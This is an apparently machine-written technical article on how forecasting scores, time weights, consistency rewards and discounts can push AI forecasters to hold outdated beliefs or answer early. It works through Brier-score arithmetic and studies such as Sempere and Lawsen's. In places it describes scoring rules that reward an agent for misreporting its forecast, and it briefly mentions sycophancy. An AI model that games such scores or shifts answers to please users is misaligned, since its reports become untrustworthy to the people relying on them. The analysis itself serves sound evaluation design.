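# When incentives for early commitment discourage AI systems from updating their beliefs

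## Beliefs, evidence and the ways an evaluation can reward commitment

Some answers that AI systems give may need revising, such as a forecast on a question that will resolve in three months, a diagnosis that later test results may overturn, or a plan for a long programming job. Developers test and train these systems with scores that can reward answering early, repeating an answer or finishing a task once begun. These behaviours are useful in some settings, but rewarding them can also penalise a system for changing its answer when the evidence changes. A system that holds outdated positions may then receive a high score.

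Suppose a forecasting agent is a language model with tools for searching the news and submitting probabilities. On the day a question opens, the agent gives a 70% chance that a company will ship a product within 100 days. On day 60 a supplier reports a delay, and the evidence as a whole now supports 40%. The agent can revise to 40%, move part of the way, or keep its forecast at 70% until the question closes. The accurate report is 40%, but whether the agent is rewarded for it depends on whether forecasts from day 60 onwards count, whether a grader deducts points for contradicting an earlier answer, and whether the agent has already spent money based on the 70% forecast.

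"Belief" here means the probability or answer that a system reports, or acts on, at a given moment, with no assumption about what goes on inside the model. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) uses a similar definition. For a yes-or-no question, a model's belief is its confidence in "Yes", and its update is its confidence after a news item minus its confidence before. A system may state one belief and act on another, so a test has to specify which it measures.

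### How far a forecast should move

Bayes' rule supplies the benchmark. Suppose that among companies that ship on time, 20% have a supplier report a delay by day 60, and among companies that miss the date, 70% do. Now picture 100 questions like this one. In 70 of them the product ships, and 14 of those 70 see a delay report. In the other 30 it does not ship, and 21 of those see one. That makes 35 questions with a report, and the product ships in 14 of them:

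P(ships | report) = (0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.14 / 0.35 = 0.40

The same arithmetic applies when no report appears, which happens in 65 of the 100 questions. The product ships in 56 of those 65, or 86%. An agent that has seen no report by day 60 should therefore have gradually raised its forecast. A test that uses "no news" as a control, on the assumption that the right forecast never changes, would mark this agent wrong for reasoning correctly.

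A justified revision is a change of the size and direction that the new evidence supports, here from 70% to 40%. Under-reaction means moving in the right direction by too little, or not moving at all. Over-reaction means moving too far, or moving when there is no new evidence. *Fooling Yourself* (2026), a study of how narratives shape people's beliefs, puts both on one scale with a number λ (lambda):

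log-odds after = log-odds before + λ × log(likelihood ratio)

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the news if the event will happen, divided by its probability if the event will not. Here it is 0.2 / 0.7. With λ = 1, the agent follows Bayes' rule and moves to 40%. With λ = 0.5, it moves only to about 55.5%, and with λ = 1.5, it moves too far, to 26%. An agent that read the delay report and raised its estimate to 75% would have a negative λ. Entrenchment is a systematic tendency to move further towards what one already leaned to, and it is a worse fault than updating too little.

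### What the Brier score pays for

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the true chance on day 60 is 40%, four possible reports have the following expected scores.

| Report on day 60 | Score if it ships | Score if it does not | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% (no revision) | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
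| 55% (about half the justified move) | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| 40% (justified revision) | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 10% (over-reaction) | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.33 |

Overshooting by 30 points gives the same expected Brier score as not moving, because the report affects the score only through its squared distance from the true belief. For a report r and a true belief p, the expected score is (r − p)² + p(1 − p), which *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) gives with the sign reversed. The second term, 0.24 here, comes from the uncertainty of the event itself.

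The Brier score is *proper* because the gap is smallest when r equals p. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the distribution they believe, and strictly proper if no other report does equally well. Many natural-looking rules are not proper. The *Scores FAQ* of the forecasting platform Metaculus gives the example of a score equal to the probability the forecaster assigned to whatever happened. For the question "Will this die show a six?", this rule rewards exaggeration, because the honest report of 1/6 scores 0.72 on average while a report of 5% scores 0.80.

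Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its current belief, but the rule doesn't guarantee that the forecaster has looked at the news. An agent that stopped reading on day 1 can honestly report 70% on day 61 if that is still what it believes.

A single outcome also cannot settle whether a revision was right. If the product ships after all, the agent that stayed at 70% gets a better score (0.09) than the agent that moved to 40% (0.36), although 40% was the better reading of the evidence. Yuan and colleagues therefore compare a model's revisions with those of the human crowd on Metaculus over the same news, rather than with the final result. The crowd's forecast is a proxy for the right answer and can also be wrong, but it was made without hindsight.

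### Three incentives to stay put

A forecaster's score can depend on when their forecasts were standing. Metaculus averages the score over the whole time a question is open and counts the time before the first forecast as zero, so anyone who expects to score above zero gains by starting early. The platform has also used coverage, the share of a question's lifetime during which a forecaster had a forecast standing, "to incentivize early predictions". These rules don't reward leaving a forecast out of date, because each day works like a separate question and the average stays proper as long as the organisers fix the weights of the days in advance. But timing rules can reduce the value of a late revision, as calculated in the next section, and some reduce it to zero. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* (2026) ranks entrants and divides $10,000 using a snapshot of all forecasts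 standing on 17 January. Entrants can keep updating all year, but later updates don't affect the contest.

Consistency training rewards a model for giving the same answer across turns, wordings or samples. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train on relations between answers as well as on single answers. Their simplest version scores a pair of answers 0 if they are consistent and −1 if they are not. For example, in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026), a model that compares two responses gets +1 for reaching the same verdict when their order is swapped and −1 for reaching a different one. The order carries no evidence, so this reward does not penalize justified changes of verdict. *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026) describes training that goes further,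 rewarding agreement among a model's own sampled answers even when nobody knows the right one.

The danger is in demanding the same answer to two inputs that differ in evidence, such as the question on day 59 and the question on day 61. The framework from Pres and colleagues distinguishes changes to the input that should leave the output alone from changes, such as learning a new fact, that should carry through to every answer the fact bears on. A designer who treats the delay report as the first kind of change will penalize the agent for moving to 40%.

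Pressure to stay with a course of action concerns what a system does more than what it says. Suppose the agent acted on its 70% estimate and spent $6,000 on a launch campaign that needs $4,000 more. After the delay report, the agent should continue only if a 40% chance of a launch justifies spending another $4,000. The $6,000 is a sunk cost, which the agent cannot recover whatever it decides, so it should not affect the decision. Spending more *because* of it is escalation of commitment. But an evaluation can produce the same behaviour with no error on the agent's part. If the grader gives credit only for finished campaigns, the agent has to finish to score, and an observer who sees only that it continued cannot tell which explanation holds.

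### How an incentive reaches a model

A score changes a system's behaviour only if it reaches the system somehow, whether through the training reward, a rule stated in the prompt, developers' choice of which systems to keep, or the software that controls when answers may change.

In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers to a question, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. The model can learn this way without being told the scoring rule. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions that require combining information from several paragraphs. With a plain right-or-wrong reward, the model's calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right) was 0.37. Adding a Brier term to the reward reduced it to 0.03, while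 accuracy barely changed, from 63% to 62%.

Different proper rules can still produce different results in training, though. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B separately on five proper rules, with the same data and settings. On 965 held-out questions, calibration error ranged from 0.043 under the logarithmic rule to 0.095 under a rule that concentrates on probabilities near 50%. The main comparison used one training run per rule, so the smaller gaps between rules deserve little weight. Both experiments show that rewards shape the confidence models report, but neither required a model to revise a forecast.

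Stating the scoring rule in the prompt has a weaker effect, which varies with the model. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, told four frontier models of late 2025 how much credit they would get for abstaining. If abstaining earns 75% of the credit for a correct answer, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. The models abstained more as the credit rose, but with the credit at 75% and at 90%, all four would have scored better by never answering. The stated number had almost no effect on much smaller open models. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found that adding one line limiting the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than one percentage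 point. A test of whether "early answers earn more" makes a model stubborn should therefore keep the wording fixed and vary only the numbers, since a change in wording may itself produce the effect.

An evaluation can shape AI systems even if no model is trained on its scores, because developers keep what does well on leaderboards. Kalai and colleagues point out that this affects the choice of data, architectures and algorithms. They tested a simple safeguard in which a model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. For Gemini 3 Pro, the safeguard cut accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61, while a score that deducts a point for each error rose from 0.43 to 0.52. A team that ranks its systems by accuracy would reject the safeguard. Similarly, a leaderboard that counts only one early forecast gives developers no reason to build a component that rereads the news. Metaculus ranked the 173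 bots in its spring 2026 tournament by spot peer scores, which compare the forecasts in place at one set time, and noted when announcing the summer round that its normal bot tournaments do not require updating.

The software around a model can prevent it from revising a forecast. Metaculus' *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results* describes a tournament in which ten questions opened together at a random hour each weekday and closed when the hour ended, so no bot could respond to the next day's news, even if its model would have revised the forecast. A script that skips any question with a forecast already on file also prevents revision. Metaculus also runs a smaller contest in which bots update throughout each question's lifetime. An unchanged forecast is evidence about the model only in a setting like that.

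If a score is computed afterwards and isn't used in training, prompts or selection, it can mis-measure a model but cannot make it resist updating. Kalai and colleagues make this point about penalties applied at the scoring stage, which are "invisible to the model". Showing that a model holds outdated positions therefore takes separate evidence from showing that an incentive caused it to. Yuan and colleagues found that models often updated in the right direction on news, but by too little. They varied the news but not the incentives, so their result is evidence that models under-react but does not show why. To test whether an incentive is the cause, researchers need to compare the same model on the same evidence with and without the incentive.

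### Why some persistence is right

Much evidence is weak, and updating too much on it is also an error. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) gave 500 people signals of 16 different strengths about an event with even odds. People updated too little on strong signals and too much on weak ones, and the switch came at a signal that should move a belief from 50% to 64%. They treated the very weakest signals as if they were twice as strong. Prices in sports betting and stock options followed a similar pattern, moving too much while the outcome was far off, which is when early forecasts are in place.

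Language models can also update too much. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), every model over-reacted to new data on every dataset, both in the beliefs it stated and in the experiments it selected. A designer who assumes that models update too little, and rewards larger updates to compensate, could make such a system worse. Prompts can also affect how much a model updates. The standard prompt for Metaculus's own bots includes the statement that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome", so a bot that hardly changes its forecast may just be following its prompt.

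Revising also takes computation and a reader's attention, and it disrupts plans that rest on the old number. Under the Brier score, the expected benefit of a revision is the square of the gap between the old probability and the justified one. Moving from 70% to a justified 40% improves the expected score by 0.09, while moving from 42% to 40% improves it by 0.0004. If the drawbacks of each revision are equivalent to losing 0.001 on the score, the agent should make the large correction and skip the small one.

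Some challenges contain no evidence. Pres and colleagues treat sycophancy, the habit of shifting an answer towards a user's stated opinion, as a failure to keep an answer stable when nothing relevant has changed. If one agent lowers its confidence from 70% to 40% because a user asks "Are you sure?" and another does so after reading the supplier's report, a test that only counts revisions would credit both.

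## Calculating what a time-weighted score pays for a revision

A time-weighted score measures a forecaster's error on each day of a question and averages the errors, giving each day a weight. With the Brier score it is

score = Σ wₜ (rₜ − x)² / Σ wₜ

where wₜ is the weight of day t, rₜ is the probability standing on that day, x is the outcome (1 or 0), and both sums run over every day of the question. Suppose the organisers fix the weights before the question opens. The forecast standing on day 60 then affects only the term for day 60, so under a proper rule the best report for each day is that day's belief.

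This holds whether the weights rise or fall. *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (2018) likewise shows that a proper rule stays proper when multiplied by a positive factor that shrinks over time. In *Forward-looking scoring rules*, Pruss (2026) proves a related result for an agent that expects to keep learning. If the agent will update by Bayes' rule at each of a fixed series of moments, the sum of its proper scores is itself a proper score.

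The formula also gives the price of standing still. Suppose a forecaster holds the report p when its belief is q. As the previous section showed, this adds (p − q)² to its expected Brier score on each remaining day. With the time weights applied, the total is

cost of holding p = (p − q)² × (share of the total weight still to come)

A forecaster who makes only half of the warranted revision still gets three quarters of the gain. If the evidence supports 40%, for example, moving from 70% to 55% shrinks the squared gap from 0.09 to 0.0225. The Brier score therefore penalizes a forecaster who ignores the news much more than one who habitually under-reacts to it.

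### The 100-day case

The agent from the previous section holds 70% on a 100-day question, although the evidence supports 40% from day 60. The squared gap is 0.09, and days 60 to 100 are 41 of the 100 days. The table shows the gain from revising on day 60 and then holding 40% to the end. The final column shows the last day on which the same revision would still be worth making if each revision carried a penalty of 0.02 on the score.

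| Time weights | Share of weight from day 60 | Gain from revising | Gain minus a cost of 0.02 | Last day worth revising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising (wₜ = t) | 65% | 0.058 | +0.038 | 89 |
| Equal | 41% | 0.037 | +0.017 | 78 |
| Falling (wₜ = 101 − t) | 17% | 0.015 | −0.005 | 54 |
| First forecast only | 0% | 0 | −0.020 | none |

If the agent loses nothing by revising, holding 70% is never the better choice. Under the falling weights it gains 0.015 by reporting its true belief, and if only the first forecast counts it neither gains nor loses. Time weights discourage revision only when revising involves some loss, such as search fees, computing time or a penalty on long outputs. If that loss is 0.02, the agent does better by holding 70% under both rules.

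The same penalty also determines which changes of belief are too small to report. On day 60, a revision is worth reporting only if it exceeds about 18 percentage points under the rising weights, 22 under equal weights and 34 under the falling ones. An agent that ignores a 20-point change under equal weights may therefore be responding sensibly to the penalty.

Revising on day 60 gains less if the agent will revise again on day 80 whatever happens, because the earlier revision then improves only the 20 days in between. Under equal weights, the gain drops from 0.037 to 0.018. The agent also often has to decide whether to search before it knows what it will find. In the previous section's example, it had a 35% chance of finding a delay report and moving to 40%, and a 65% chance of finding none and moving to 86%. The average squared move is 0.048, so a search on day 60 is worth about 0.031 under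 the rising weights, 0.020 under equal weights and 0.008 under the falling ones. With equal weights, an agent that already knows about the delay should give up 0.02 to submit a revision, but an agent that doesn't know would only about break even by giving up 0.02 to search.

Rising weights don't always reward prompt revision. If the same 30-point change of belief comes on day 10 and the agent waits ten days to report it, the delay worsens the score by 0.009 under equal weights, 0.003 under the rising weights and 0.015 under the falling weights. A designer who wants prompt revision throughout has a reason to choose equal weights.

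These figures are all averages over many questions. The expected advantage of revising reaches twice its standard error only after about 43 independent questions like this one, so a handful of questions can't show whether an agent's revisions improve its score on average.

### Raising the reward for looking again

A designer can also change the stakes and the scoring rule. Doubling the stakes doubles every gain in the table but leaves the computing cost the same, which would make the day-60 revision worthwhile even under the falling weights. In *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2020) model an expert who must predict a biased coin and can pay for practice flips. Every proper rule rewards honest reporting, but some give the expert much more reason than others to pay for another flip. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026)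 considers a designer who doesn't know how much it costs the agent to gather information, and searches for the rule that keeps the agent gathering it up to the highest possible cost.

Li and Libgober (2023), in *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn*, model a forecaster whose search is private and takes effort, and who can lie about what it found. In the contracts that get the most effort, the reward available to a forecaster who has found nothing declines over time, because a rising reward would tempt it to do no work and invent a result later. Li and Libgober also found that one report at the end can draw out as much effort as any schedule of dated rewards if a finding settles the question, or if findings can only point one way, as a delay report does. Their model has no public forecast that goes out of date during the search, so it covers how hard a forecaster searches but not how soon users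 hear the result.

### The time-weighted Brier family

Scores also need a rule for the days before a forecaster's first forecast. *Individual foresight* (Schuler, Murmann and colleagues, 2025) compares four versions of the Brier score that handle those days differently. In the table, dₜ is the squared error on day t, summed over all possible answers. T is the number of days the question is open for forecasting, A is the number of days on which this forecaster had a forecast standing, and C is the number of possible answers.

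| Score | Formula | Error on a day with no forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | (1/A) × Σ dₜ over the A days | left out |
| Mean daily Brier score | (1/T) × Σ dₜ over all T days | that day's average error among those with a forecast |
| Ignorance-prior Brier score | (1/T) × Σ dₜ over all T days | 1 − 1/C |
| Time-weighted Brier score | Σ wₜdₜ / Σ wₜ over all T days, with rising wₜ | 1 − 1/C |

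Because dₜ covers both "yes" and "no", these scores are twice as large as the single-component Brier scores used so far. An absent forecaster gets 0.5 on a yes-or-no question, instead of the 0.25 it would get under the single-component version. A penalty of 0.02 in the earlier table corresponds to 0.04 here.

The plain Brier score rewards waiting. Suppose an agent looks at the news only once, on day 60. If it forecasts 70% from day 1 and revises on day 60, it can expect a single-component Brier score of 0.19, where lower is better. If it makes no forecast until day 60, the first 59 days aren't scored and it can expect 0.16, a better score even though users had no forecast for two months. The ignorance-prior version scores the missed days as a 50% forecast, so the agent can expect 0.21 if it waits and does better by starting early. The mean daily version fills in the missed days with the other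 forecasters' average score. As Schuler and colleagues point out, this still rewards anyone who expects to do worse than the crowd for waiting while the crowd improves.

For the time-weighted score, Schuler and colleagues considered weights that rise in proportion to t, in proportion to √t, along an S-shaped curve that is steepest halfway, or exponentially. In the 100-day case, the gain from revising on day 60 is 0.058, 0.049, 0.073 and 0.090 respectively, again in single-component terms. Exponential weighting gives the largest gain, but almost none of it depends on revising promptly. The final day has 63% of the weight, so an agent that learns of the delay on day 60 loses less than 0.005 by waiting until day 98 to revise.

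They argue that late errors should count more because forecasting gets easier as information arrives. An error on day 95 is then stronger evidence of poor foresight than an error on day 5, and a forecaster who is right early and wrong late was probably lucky. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) supports the premise for AI forecasters, reporting that the Brier scores of both language models and prediction markets generally improved as resolution approached.

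One objection to giving late forecasts more weight is that people often have to act on early ones, which makes early accuracy more valuable. Schuler and colleagues answer that early accuracy leads to consistently good decisions only when it comes from real foresight, since a lucky forecaster will later be unlucky, and that decision-makers often reverse good decisions because of worse forecasts that come later. This is a reasonable defence of late weights for measuring skill, but not for measuring usefulness. A company that must book its launch campaign by day 30 gets nothing from an excellent forecast on day 95, so its score should put most of the weight before day 30 and will then give little reward for later revisions.

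In simulations by Schuler and colleagues where more skilled forecasters also started earlier and updated more often, most of the rising weights measured true skill more consistently than the other scores did. This advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the links between skill and those two habits. The later section on forecasting tournaments covers results from real forecasters.

### When the weights depend on the answer

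The calculations so far assume that the weights don't depend on how the question turns out. That is false for many questions, because only one answer can be confirmed early. A product can ship on day 40, but nobody can be sure it has missed the deadline until day 100. If the organisers average over the days a question was open, an early "yes" gives each of those days more weight.

Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, showed how badly a time-weighted score can go wrong. They examined the score then used on Good Judgment Open and related platforms, which averaged the Brier score from a question's opening to its actual resolution. In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening. If it happens, the question resolves "yes" after two weeks; otherwise, it resolves "no" after a year. A forecaster reports p for the first two weeks and, if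 the question is still open, 0 afterwards, when the answer is certain.

If the event happens, those two weeks are the whole life of the question, and the score is (1 − p)². If it doesn't happen, they are 2 weeks out of 52, the remaining 50 add no error, and the score is (2/52) × p². The expected score is therefore

E(p) = 0.1 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p²

It is lowest where its slope is zero:

−0.2 × (1 − p) + 1.8 × (2/52) × p = 0, which gives p = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.0346) ≈ 0.74

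A forecaster who believes 10% should report 74%. The honest report has an expected score of 0.081 and the inflated one 0.026, where lower is better. The distortion grows as the early period becomes a smaller share of the whole. Sempere and Lawsen calculate that a forecaster who believes 1%, on a question that could end after one day or run for two years, should report 99.86%. Their own formula actually gives about 88%, which is still a large exaggeration.

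The same calculation works for any weights. If an error counts a times when the answer is "yes" and b times when it is "no", a forecaster with belief q does best to report

aq / (aq + b(1 − q))

which equals q only when a and b are equal (or when the forecaster is already certain). Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, state the general result: multiplying a strictly proper score by a factor that differs between outcomes in general stops it from being strictly proper.

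This can make an agent look stubborn. Suppose the product, if it ships, will ship at the end of day 80. Averaging up to the actual resolution gives each day a weight of 1/80 if it ships and 1/100 if it doesn't. After the delay report on day 60, an agent that believes 40% should report 45%. With linearly rising weights, again averaged only up to resolution, it should report 51%. An evaluator would then see the agent make only 19 points of a justified 30-point revision and might diagnose under-reaction, even though the score rewarded the agent for stopping there.

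The time-weighted Brier score can therefore reward misreporting on questions that may resolve early. Schuler and colleagues prove it strictly proper, but their formula divides by the weights of the days on which a question "was forecastable". If an organiser counts only the days before the question actually resolves, the score has this problem, and the rising weights make it worse. In Sempere and Lawsen's example, linear daily weights would raise the optimal report from 74% to 99%.

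Weights can also depend on the answer less visibly. Schuler and colleagues mention that one could set them afterwards, for instance from each day's number of newspaper reports, though they recommend setting them in advance. An event that is about to happen usually attracts more coverage than one that isn't, so weights based on coverage would reward the forecaster for leaning towards "yes". Metaculus once gave a 50% bonus on a forecaster's final prediction, but only when the question closed before it resolved. On a question where "yes" can only come early, this gives extra weight to "no". In the simplest case, a forecaster who thinks "yes" has a 10% chance would do best to report about 7%. Metaculus dropped the bonus for questions closing after 30 April 2022 because it decided the bonus did more harm than good.

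### Scoring zero until the scheduled close

The repair is to divide by the scheduled length of the question, even if it resolves early, and to give every day between the early resolution and the scheduled close a score of zero. Metaculus calls this score truncation. In Sempere and Lawsen's example, the first two weeks then have a weight of 2/52 whether or not the event happens:

E(p) = (2/52) × [0.1 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × p²]

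The factor 2/52 no longer affects the choice of p, and the best report is 10%. The agent in the product example should likewise give 40% after the delay report, because each day now has a weight of 1/100 for both answers. Metaculus uses the example of whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030. Without truncation, forecasters could score better by starting near 100%, while only a "yes" can end the question, and lowering their forecasts later.

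The zeros after an early resolution don't affect incentives, because no forecast can change them, and any other fixed number would work as well. Days before the first forecast are different, because the forecaster chooses when to start. On Metaculus's baseline scale, a pure guess earns zero, so zero is a sensible score for days without a forecast. On a raw Brier scale, zero is a perfect score, so giving it for those days would reward people for never forecasting. A designer who uses raw Brier scores should instead fill the days before the first forecast with the score an ignorance prior would earn.

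A drawback of truncation is that questions that resolve early count for less. If an event happens on day 10 of a 100-day question, a forecaster who confidently predicted it gets only a tenth of the credit available for a question that runs its full length. Sempere and Lawsen note that this regularly confuses new users.

Truncation is unnecessary if the closing date is the same for every answer and known in advance. In *FutureSim*, a replay benchmark for AI agents (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026), each question stays open until a resolution date that the agents can read in their task file. Because an agent knows before it forecasts how many days the question will be open, an average over those days keeps its weights fixed.

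A fixed end point also works for forecasts of *when* something will happen. In *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) discuss flood forecasts that run for 168 hours. One sound method gives a Brier score to the forecast probability that the river will have flooded by each moment up to hour 168, then adds up the scores. It works even if no flood comes in that time. They prove that no comparable method exists for a forecast of the average time until the flood, so a designer should ask for probabilities or quantiles such as the median.

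### Forecasters who prefer early rewards

Truncation fixes the score, but Hoga and Lehmann show that the distortion returns if the forecaster values early rewards more than late ones. Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening early and a 30% chance of happening late, for a total of 50%. If the forecaster values a reward received early 1.5 times as much as one received at the end, the best report under the Brier score is 54.5%. If an early end could only mean "no", the best report would be too low instead.

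They looked for this effect in the records of 202 active Metaculus forecasters, whose scores arrive soon after a question resolves. For events that happened 30% of the time, the average forecast was 32.9% when the answer would come on a fixed date and 36.4% when the event could happen early. They compared each forecaster's own predictions across the two groups of questions and balanced the groups by topic. People may also overestimate how soon things happen, which would produce much the same pattern. But the bias reversed in a small set of questions that asked whether something would *not* happen, which is evidence against this explanation.

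Hoga and Lehmann's preferred remedy is to ask about a fixed date and withhold the reward until then. Increasing later rewards to offset impatience, or correcting the forecasts afterwards, requires knowing how impatient the forecasters are or how much they distort their forecasts. Removing rewards removes the incentive to be accurate. The problem could also arise in training an AI agent if developers use a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less, and deliver the reward as soon as a question resolves. Delivering every reward at the scheduled close would avoid this.

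## When an early answer is final: time discounts and premature commitment

Forecasters who can revise a forecast can correct an early mistake and still improve their score for the remaining days. In many tasks, though, an agent acts only once, as when it cancels a booking or sends a patient home, so it can use later evidence only by waiting for it. If waiting reduces the reward, the agent may earn the most reward by answering before it has seen much evidence.

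### The discounted stopping rule

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns nothing, and each search multiplies the reward by a discount r. The agent should search once more only if

r × (accuracy after the search) > accuracy now

Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of being right if it answers now and a 75% chance if it searches once first. With r = 0.9, searching earns 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 on average and answering now earns 0.70, so the agent should answer now. The break-even discount is 0.70 / 0.75, or about 0.933. With r = 0.95, searching earns 0.7125 and is the better choice.

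The agent that answers at once gets the higher score over 1,000 questions at r = 0.9, but it gives users 50 more wrong answers. Whether this is a fault depends on where the discount came from. If an answer really loses a tenth of its value to the user during a search, the agent serves its users well. If the designer chose 0.9 to save computing time, users get worse answers and may not benefit from the saving.

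A discount discourages confident agents most. At r = 0.9, a search is worthwhile only if it raises accuracy from 30% to more than 33%, or from 70% to more than 78%. An agent that is over 90% confident should never search, because even a certain answer would then earn only 0.9. Overconfidence therefore leads to early answers. Suppose an agent is right 70% of the time but believes it is right 92% of the time, and a search would raise its accuracy to 85%. Searching would earn 0.765 on average instead of 0.70, but the agent answers immediately because it expects to earn 0.92 now and at most 0.9 after a search.

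An agent that looks only one search ahead can also stop too early. Suppose the first search isn't worth making on its own, but a second would raise accuracy from 75% to 95%. Making both gives an expected reward of 0.81 × 0.95 = 0.77, where 0.81 is the discount after two searches. An evaluator should therefore work out the best plan over several searches before calling an agent's stopping point wrong.

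In the first example, an agent that responds to the score will answer immediately at r = 0.90 and search at r = 0.95. If it still answers immediately at r = 1, where searching carries no penalty, the discount isn't the reason.

A designer can set a minimum accuracy instead of a discount. *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) models a decision-maker that must keep querying language models until its chance of error falls below a threshold, and tries to minimize cost and delay.

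### Whether models respond to a stated discount

In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) stated such discounts in the prompt and let Qwen3-8B, a small open model, decide when to stop. In their simplest task, one of three boxes holds a prize. The model can commit to a guess or check a box first, but each check multiplies the reward by a discount factor. The best policy is to commit once the probability that some box holds the prize exceeds the discount factor, and otherwise to check the most likely box.

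The model followed this policy in 23% of 100 games when the prompt left out the boxes' probabilities, and in 94% when it included them. The 23% figure is weak evidence of bad reasoning, since nobody can follow the policy reliably without the probabilities. But with its reasoning mode switched off, the model followed the policy in only 20% of games even when the prompt included the probabilities.

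The second task used 1,000 factual questions, which the model could answer from memory or after retrieving a document. Each question had a discount drawn at random between 0.1 and 0.65. These discounts are harsh, since even the mildest removes about a third of the reward.

| Policy | Questions with retrieval | Accuracy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 0% | 22.6% | 0.226 |
| Always retrieve | 100% | 57.8% | 0.213 |
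| Model chooses, reasoning off | 97.7% | 61.9% | 0.244 |
| Model chooses, reasoning on | 61.4% | 50.1% | 0.283 |
| Model chooses, reasoning on, calibrated probabilities supplied | 65.3% | 51.2% | 0.293 |

Never retrieving earned a higher reward than always retrieving, even though it was less than half as accurate. The policy with the highest reward answered about 51 of every 100 questions correctly, while the model that nearly always retrieved answered 62.

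With reasoning enabled but no probabilities supplied, the model adapted only weakly to the discount. It tended to answer if it could produce a plausible candidate and to retrieve otherwise. Its stated confidence was also poorly calibrated, with an error of 0.62. Since fewer than a quarter of its unaided answers were right, most of that error must have been overconfidence. Ding and colleagues fitted a correction on separate questions, which cut the error to 0.03, and put the corrected probability in the prompt. The model then retrieved much more often under mild discounts than under harsh ones, though its average reward rose only slightly.

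In a third task, the model had to load a data file whose format it didn't know. Each format test and each attempt to run code discounted the reward. Reinforcement learning on the discounted reward raised the average reward from 0.229 to 0.259, but the trained model always ran a test before trying any code, even when trying code reduced the reward only slightly. Training on a discounted reward therefore doesn't necessarily make an agent hasty. Supplying estimated probabilities for each format during training raised the average reward to 0.268 and made the model's choices vary with the size of the discounts. The evidence comes from one 8-billion-parameter model, so larger models may respond differently.

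### How a deadline changes what reasoning is worth

With a hard deadline, an answer keeps its full value until the cutoff and then counts for nothing. In *Late but Valuable*, Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026) simulated decisions to accept or reject a laboratory sample under such a deadline. Accepting a good sample earned 1 point, accepting a bad one lost 1, and rejecting earned about 0. If the model's answer came late, the system rejected the sample.

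One experiment compared Claude Haiku 5.5 answering directly with the same model in a mode that lets it reason first. Across 600 decisions, the reasoning mode's advantage was 0.005 points per decision with a 2.1-second deadline and 0.123 points with a 60-second deadline. A developer who tested only the short deadline would conclude that reasoning adds almost nothing.

The researchers replayed 1,200 recorded decisions to see which answers the deadline removed. On average, reasoning-mode answers that missed the 2.1-second deadline were worth 0.25 points more than rejecting, while those that met it were worth only 0.05 points more. Of the answers that met it, 96% had used no reasoning. In one case, the sample was almost certainly good, but the direct answer was to reject it. The reasoned answer was to accept the sample, but it came after the deadline.

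Reporting speed and quality separately hides this pattern. In the replay, 45% of reasoning-mode answers were on time and the average answer was worth 0.16, which suggests a delivered value of 0.073 per decision, but the actual value was 0.023. The overestimate shrank to about a factor of two when Barazandeh and colleagues compared similar decisions. Harder decisions may take longer and offer more to gain, so the replay doesn't prove that the extra reasoning created the extra value.

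In a repeat with 300 new decisions, late answers were again worth more, but the direct mode's lead at the short deadline did not reappear. The researchers detected no effect of the deadline for Claude Sonnet 5.5, whose direct answers were already good.

The deadline appears to have worked mainly by discarding answers rather than by making the model hurry. In a later check on Haiku and the larger Claude Opus 5.5, stating the real deadline in the prompt instead of 60 seconds changed the delivered value by an estimated 0.02 at most, although the uncertainty allows for changes of up to 0.048. A developer choosing between modes based on such a test would still have a reason to prefer the one that reasons less.

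It also matters when the clock starts. When it started as the measurement arrived, rather than when the request was sent, preparation and queueing alone made at least 96.5% of answers in both modes miss the 2.1-second deadline. One remedy is to request both a direct and a reasoned answer, and use the direct one only if the reasoned one is late. In a replay across five deadlines, this scored an average of 0.008 points more per decision than the better single mode and cost 1.78 times as much as reasoning alone. A live test was inconclusive.

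### Measures that penalise late alerts

The eRisk shared tasks have tested early detection since 2017. In the depression task, systems read social-media users' messages in order and flag anyone who shows signs of depression. Parapar, Perez and colleagues (2025) explain in *Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2025* that a system can postpone an alert indefinitely but cannot withdraw one it has issued.

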